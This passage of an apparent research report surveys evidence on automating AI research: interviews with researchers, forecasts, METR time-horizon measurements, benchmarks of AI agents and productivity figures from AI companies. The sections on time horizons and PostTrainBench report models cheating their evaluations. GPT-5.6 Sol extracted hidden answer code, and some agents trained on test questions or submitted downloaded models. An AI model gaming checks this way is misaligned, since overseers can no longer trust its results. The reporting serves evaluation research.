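Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI tools first make programmers faster, then AI systems take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally the systems run whole cycles of research themselves. One company researcher thought a model "really good at coding" would already be close to very good at machine-learning research. Another expected gradual change and objected to the idea that somebody would one day switch on self-improvement and find that it worked.

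Twenty of the 25 interviewees placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk by making AI generally more capable. Yet 16 interviewees expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both. A person can take precautions against an event without thinking it probable, so the figure of 20 is a poor measure of how many expected an explosion. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement.

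The doubts were mostly about particular bottlenecks. Eleven interviewees named compute as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen instead thought AI systems could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad.

A PhD student explained why AI systems might find it so hard to recognize the best research ideas. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Human experts with decades of experience also struggle to pick out the exceptional ones. A researcher at a large technology company considered this testable, and would think an explosion more likely if models got better at judging ideas in fields they had not trained on. There is some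 evidence of such progress. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed.

The interviewees also discussed whether outsiders would see this happening. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy argued that selling such a model would help competitors and use up chips the company needed for its own research. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might produce research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors, and that secrets leak when employees change jobs.

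These counts describe 25 people and can't be generalized to the profession. Field and colleagues found seven of them through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and contacts made in an AI safety training programme. They also asked for recommendations of people who might disagree. Field alone developed the categories for the transcripts, and used the AI system Claude to sort interviewees' positions for the comparisons between companies and universities.

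A much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives a different impression of what worries researchers. It gathered about 50 per cent more responses than Grace's 2023 wave, though its response rate was 4 per cent. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team member who read thousands of written answers describes the concerns as more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction suggests. People recruited partly for their interest in automated AI research would naturally rank it higher among their concerns.

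### Why companies and universities differ

Researchers at the leading companies mostly told Field and colleagues that they saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. One exception was a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, reasoning that much of it is a huge search through possible settings for a model and its training, which a computer can carry out.

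The company researchers relied heavily on experience. One who had left a leading company said people there remembered what the technology was like two and four years earlier, and that the objections raised then had turned out to be wrong. The newsletter The Attack Surface reports that, according to interviewees, discussions of recursive self-improvement at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly reach chief executives.

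Academics said they were cautious because the field has a long history of broken promises and because universities reward criticism. But some researchers described pressures that have little to do with evidence. A PhD student thought that bringing up an intelligence explosion among academics risked a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher suspected that academics feared for their funding. Researchers who stay silent for such reasons may look more sceptical than they are.

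The company researchers' confidence is also subject to bias. Their employers need investors to believe that very capable systems are coming, and several sceptical interviewees suggested that this encourages exaggeration. Anonymity should have reduced this problem, because unnamed interviewees can do little to influence investors. But it doesn't prevent selection bias, since people who already believe that AI will advance quickly are more likely to join these companies. Once there, they spend their days with colleagues who agree.

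Some of the company researchers' confidence may still come from better information, since they use unreleased models and see experiments that outsiders don't. But the fast progress they had seen by 2025 happened with people still in charge of the research and more chips arriving every year. It is good evidence that AI systems will take over more research tasks, but much weaker evidence of how fast progress would be after that.

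### The warning of September 2026

The most prominent public statement is the article by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Jakub Pachocki and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, are also authors, as is Jack Clark of Anthropic. Others include the machine-learning researchers Dawn Song and Jeff Clune, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

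They are most confident about automation. They write that AI systems are on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has recently doubled about every three months. If that continued, AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

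They are more careful about an intelligence explosion. They describe the evidence that one could happen as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect, and they attach no probability to it. They think the productivity gains so far are too small to set one off, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Diminishing returns, scarce compute or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs could hold progress back, though they say that data or direct evidence is lacking on the last two. They also allow that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they regard an explosion as far from certain.

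A joint statement contains what all its authors could accept, so it reveals little about what each of them expects. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 20 per cent could sign this one as readily as someone who puts it at 80 per cent, because it concludes that governments should prepare. The article therefore conflicts less with Grace's surveys than it might seem to, since a respondent who gave a rapid explosion only a 20 per cent chance could still support its recommendations.

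Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when people believe their technology is powerful. But the article also proposes that governments consider compulsory reporting, outside evaluation of models before companies use them internally, and ways to limit how fast companies scale up automated research. These measures would slow the companies down and restrict what they can do, so advertising doesn't fully explain the warning. Hinton, Bengio and Barto gave university or non-profit affiliations.

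### Forecasts with dates

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) goes further than the joint article and puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30 per cent. Clark calls his view reluctant. He did not expect this to happen in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from start to finish, probably at a smaller scale than the leading systems.

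Clark distinguishes AI engineering from AI research. He thinks AI can already automate large parts of the engineering, and perhaps all of it. He argues that the research needs fewer brilliant ideas than outsiders imagine. Researchers occasionally invent something like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, but most of the time they enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. AI systems without much originality could do that, though they would advance more slowly than systems that had new ideas.

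Clark takes seriously the question of whether AI can be original. He mentions a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, obtained 13 solutions, and thought one of them interesting. He says mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI. He also finds it slightly discouraging that people still use a surprising move the Go program AlphaGo played ten years ago as the standard example of machine creativity.

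Clark's essay relies mainly on published papers, tests and products. Readers can check this evidence, so his position at Anthropic adds less weight to the essay than they might expect. His forecast is limited as evidence about an intelligence explosion. He predicts a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and people may disagree about whether a given system meets that description. He also predicts that the system will work autonomously, which would not necessarily make AI progress accelerate.

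OpenAI has published targets rather than probabilities. It aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had met this goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months before the end of Clark's period. OpenAI chose both targets and itself judged that it had met the first. A company may also set an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. Still, setting a target directs money and people towards the goal, which makes success somewhat more likely. Clark also treats investment as evidence. He points to start-ups founded to automate AI research, one of which had just raised $500 million, and argues that so much effort should produce at least some progress.

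### Computer scientists who expect less

François Chollet's bottleneck argument is close to the view of many of Field's interviewees, who named compute, data or the judging of ideas as a limit. It differs from doubt about whether machines can do research at all, which has become harder to defend as AI systems take on more of the work. A sceptic who shares Chollet's view could accept Clark's forecast in full.

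*From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether recursive self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion and describes two ways it might not. Self-improvement could stall because developers can't produce enough reliable feedback and evaluation for increasingly capable systems, or it could continue only by using rapidly increasing amounts of resources. In either case, AI systems would keep helping to build their successors, as they do now, but progress would not accelerate for long. The paper proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", regularities that would let researchers predict from early measurements where progress will level off.

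No such laws exist yet, and METR (2025) describes significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Some researchers expect automated AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to find out where they disagree. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events, how much acceleration they would expect under several hypothetical conditions. Unlike Grace's main question, this design separates disagreement about what AI systems will be able to do from disagreement about what would follow.

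### The record of past forecasts

Experts in AI are not experts in forecasting, and their record is poor. They have predicted some advances too early and others too late. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Grace and colleagues compared researchers' 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with later ones and found that researchers had pushed back their dates for 15. More recently, the errors have been in the other direction. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI systems have already solved such problems.

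In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most. He had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

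If commercial incentives had badly distorted the company leaders' forecasts, those forecasts should have been far too high, but Todd found that they were only a little too high. The other groups were less accurate because they were too cautious. This is a modest reason to give the companies' dates for automated research more weight than their interests alone would suggest, and to give less weight to the late dates in Grace's surveys. The record covers only 18 months of one boom, and forecasts made during the same boom tend to be wrong together, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

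Scores like these also can't settle who is right about an intelligence explosion. Revenue and test results rose while companies were adding chips and staff. A forecaster could have predicted both exactly and still be wrong about what would happen if the number of AI researchers multiplied while the supply of chips stayed the same.

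## Tests of AI systems on research work

Researchers have directly tested how much AI research AI systems can do. They have timed the systems against human experts, had them train other models, sent papers the systems wrote to reviewers, and given them questions that scientists had just finished working on. The systems do very well when a program can check the result, and much less well when a person has to judge whether the work was worth doing.

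### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated success rate. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs. The AI system itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
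2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the AI system six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

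The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's figures, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours. These two points make b about 0.8. On that curve, the model has a 91 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 34 per cent chance of completing one that takes a person a 40-hour week. A 99 per cent chance would require tasks of under four minutes, although METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks.

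The 50 per cent figure is an average over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for AI. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is roughly a threefold increase each year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found faster recent growth, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert gives these values for four models, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

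| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by less than half. Some commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* took this as a sign that noise had inflated the 50 per cent figure. The 80 per cent horizon then more than doubled with Mythos Preview, so the apparent slowdown in reliability did not last.

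METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months. This is about a tenfold increase each year.

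Growth this fast has surprised people who study it closely. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, she had already called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is near the top of the range she had thought likely in January.

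A new training method and a growing supply of chips could together explain the faster doubling without any help from AI systems doing AI research, so the faster doubling is not in itself evidence of a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability sped up in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

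An AI system that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon even though its abilities were finite. A sharp rise in the time horizon would therefore not show that AI ability was growing without limit.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The estimates for AI models also depend on which tasks are included. Changing the set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered that for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

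To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its true horizon could lie almost anywhere between 5 and 61 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reports. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, which is one reason it later added longer ones.

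When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating made its time horizon hard to estimate. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

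Even an exact figure would apply only to clean, well-specified tasks. People who take METR's tests know as little about the task beforehand as the AI system does, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new employee and may take an experienced colleague much less time. Real research also involves unclear goals and working with other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, graded the whole piece of work.

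### Tests on AI research

METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a kernel run faster. Each problem is scored numerically, and 61 experts worked on the problems for eight hours at a time. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These agents tried things quickly but gained little from more time. METR later added RE-Bench tasks to the set it uses to measure models' time horizons, which have since increased greatly.

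PostTrainBench, from March 2026, is closer to recursive self-improvement because it tests AI agents on training other AI models. Each agent has ten hours on one chip to train a small language model, which has learned only to predict text, to do well on a target test. The agent must find or create the training data and choose a method. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the developers' own trained versions of the same models. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. One trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, on which Google's own version scored 67 per cent.

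Some agents cheated here too, for example by training on the test questions or handing in a finished model they had downloaded. Others stopped early. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that somebody had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were up.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much stronger result on a research problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more able than themselves. A training method is scored by how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability it closes. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared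 their findings, and raised this to 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The 97 per cent result shows that AI systems can invent better methods when they have a clear score and can run many cheap experiments. But people chose the problem and the score, and gave each copy a different starting direction because the copies otherwise tended to settle on similar ideas. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47 per cent on new coding tasks. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it used the method to train one of its full-sized commercial models.

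Agents have also beaten people at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues cite the company Prime Intellect, whose agents searched many training configurations and beat the company's human baseline. METR (2026) uses a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, mainly because of a strong result on this test. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D.

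Training speed is convenient to score, and it also matters to the self-improvement loop. A method that reaches the same quality with less compute raises A, the algorithmic efficiency in the loop's equations, provided it also works on large models.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. Nature published a paper describing it in March 2026. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as arranged.

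Having one of three papers accepted at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference, is modest evidence of research ability. Reviewers are also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the accepted ones, although Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions.

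### Systems that improve parts of their own making

A few AI systems complete the self-improvement loop at least once. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. Another program scores each version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best as starting points for further changes. One of its improvements made a kernel used in training Gemini run 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Another recovers about 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres through better scheduling.

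AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. The gain was valuable to Google but tiny as a step in recursive self-improvement. If every generation of Gemini cut training costs by 1 per cent in this way, doubling the efficiency of training would take about 70 generations. AlphaEvolve also needs to score each version quickly, so it can improve a kernel much more easily than it can judge a new approach to training.

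The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, changes its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version tests changes instead of proving that they are improvements. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives the model tools and instructions, and has the agent modify that software. It keeps an archive of the resulting agents and chooses which to modify next partly by their scores on coding tests.

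After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and comparing several solutions before choosing one.

These gains compounded to some extent, because later agents built on the changes of earlier ones. A version in which the agent proposing changes stayed the same improved less, so better agents were also better at making improvements. But the experiment did not show acceleration. The language model inside every agent stayed fixed, and so did parts of the search process. Better software around a model can bring out more of its ability, but that ability is limited. To continue for long, the loop would also have to improve the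 model, which takes far more time and compute than rewriting its tools.

Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar without a test to score each change. They gave Claude Fable 5 the records of AI agents that had failed at research and asked it to improve the software around the agents. The model made sweeping changes based on single results, and none of the changes fixed the underlying problems. The contrast with the Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that self-improving systems depend heavily on a good way to score changes.

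### Code that passes tests, and developers who slow down

Even in ordinary programming, passing a test is a poor guide to usefulness. In a study that METR published in March 2026, maintainers of open-source software reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and would have rejected roughly half of them. A score of 50 per cent on SWE-bench can therefore mean that far fewer than half of the problems were solved to a professional's satisfaction. The agents might have produced acceptable code if they had been able to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

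METR had found a larger gap in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19 per cent longer with the tools than without. They had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Models at the time already scored well on coding tests, so neither the scores nor the developers' impressions predicted the result.

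The slowdown has not lasted. In a follow-up described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models seemed to make developers materially faster, but the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they did not want to do that work without AI. The data therefore lacked the tasks on which AI helped most, and probably understated the true speed-up. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a less meaningful measure than before.

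The original trial is therefore out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which matters for the productivity figures that AI companies report. The trial also measured how AI affected people working on familiar software, not whether an AI system could finish the work alone.

### Two unpublished research questions

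Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues wanted to test AI agents on open-ended research without relying on a fixed score or ordinary peer review. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent receives the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, grade the agent's work.

Kirgis and colleagues ran two such evaluations in the summer of 2026, using papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full internet access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a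 leading conference.

The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had completed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents with code to reproduce the results. Twelve of the project's members had made predictions beforehand. Most correctly predicted that the papers would fail, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

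The agents went wrong in choosing what to do. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but they dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. The paper's human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

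The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. One of these reviewers, a copy of the model that received only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although they needed a new approach to address the criticism.

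Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that its leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. When the team repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the model found a better, real-world dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and again made no original contribution. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or one set of tools, though newer models may do better.

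### Choosing experiments

METR has found a similar weakness using different tests. METR (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model it had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a job its own staff do. The staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results carry extra weight because METR tested newer models than the Kapoor team did and does not share that team's reputation for scepticism.

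Chan and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, including the work on predicting which ideas would succeed and cases in which AI systems chose the next step in a research project better than experts did. But choosing between options already written down is easier than noticing that all of them are bad. Opus 4.8's agents had the most trouble noticing this, and kept improving papers they should have abandoned.

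Whether judgement will improve as fast as coding depends partly on whether AI systems can grade research. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good papers from bad, developers could train models on their verdicts with reinforcement learning, as they already do with checkable answers in mathematics and code. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations recommended rejecting bad papers. But Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to test the reviewers on, so they could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected almost everything.

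As long as people have to choose which experiments to run, their time is a bottleneck in the self-improvement loop, of the kind Thorstad described. Carrying out experiments faster will eventually stop speeding up the loop unless people also choose them faster.

Companies could instead let AI systems choose ideas poorly and make up for it by trying more of them. This works when each experiment takes little compute, as in the speedrun. When experiments take a lot of compute, poor choices waste compute that more agents can't replace. Suppose a company's chips allow 1,000 experiments a month. If one in ten leads to an improvement, the company gets 100 improvements, but if AI systems choose so poorly that only one in fifty does, it gets 20, however many agents it runs.

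AI systems with excellent judgement would not guarantee an explosion either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions and is one of Chan's co-authors, divides the self-improvement loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Tests like these mainly concern the first link. The second could still fail for lack of compute to run experiments, and the third could fail if new improvements become too hard to find. METR's November report on Anthropic made Davidson much more confident that full automation is near, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

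The loop may also need less judgement than academic research does. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. If Jack Clark is right that progress comes mostly from enlarging systems and fixing what breaks, then much of the work is improving a known score, which AI systems are already good at. Even then, somebody must decide which small-scale results will hold for a large model. Anthropic's automated researchers found a method that almost closed the gap on small models, but it brought no clear benefit in the one place the company tried it at full size.

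## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies and in public records

AI companies can observe how AI affects research that they actually use, some of it at full scale. Their measurements vary in how directly they track the pace of AI progress. The share of code that AI writes and the amount each employee produces are the least direct. The share of research tasks that AI completes and researchers' estimates of their own speed-up are more direct, and growth in the models' abilities is the most direct. Large gains tend to be smaller when measured more directly. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code as in 2024, but by an outside estimate its models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

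### Code and output per person

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. This share is a poor measure of speed. Output would be five times as high if people wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, but unchanged if Claude wrote only what people would have written themselves.

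The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

When code takes less effort to write, people also use it for less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup, so it evidently hadn't thought the result worth four years of an engineer's time. In a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that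 coding agents alone make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic also tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company's real training runs did not become 52 times cheaper, and experts have usually already optimised the code for such runs, which leaves less to gain. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

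### Research tasks

In May 2026 Anthropic's coding agent succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks that employees gave it, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the task without correction. Anthropic later reported that the share of work Claude did autonomously, under high-level supervision, rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Even if people spent no time on that 26 per cent, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast unless the other 74 per cent also sped up.

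OpenAI reported in September how much its agents worked, and in November it estimated how often they succeeded. According to its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents in October completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

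The 46 per cent success rate covers only tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over, so it does not measure the share of all its research that agents can do. The trend is also hard to interpret, because the success rate understates the improvement if people give harder tasks to better agents. Ten three-hour tasks would take a person 30 hours. Agents with this success rate would save about 14 of those hours, minus the time it takes to check all ten results for failures.

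Anthropic also tested how well models choose what to do next, which is a different skill from completing a task. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, but the improvement is encouraging for automated research.

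### Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up

In surveys, researchers estimate how much more they get done with AI. Claude users whom Anthropic surveyed in November 2025 reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold, according to *wunan's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These were heavy users, and the higher mean suggests that a few gave very large numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By the autumn, informal reports from staff had reached about twelvefold.

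Anthropic thinks the true productivity gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for not explaining what it asked employees or how long they spent answering. The wording of the question could change the answer a lot, because someone who produces four times as many experiments, many of them optional, has not necessarily made four times as much progress on the important ones. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

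METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, had since shown that the model could not do the research. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

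### From faster researchers to better models

If researchers work ten times faster, their models don't improve ten times faster. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by asking how much faster researchers must have become if the overall pace of improvement has doubled.

Model ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of improvement a year. For overall progress to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the improvement, their contribution would have to rise 2.5-fold.

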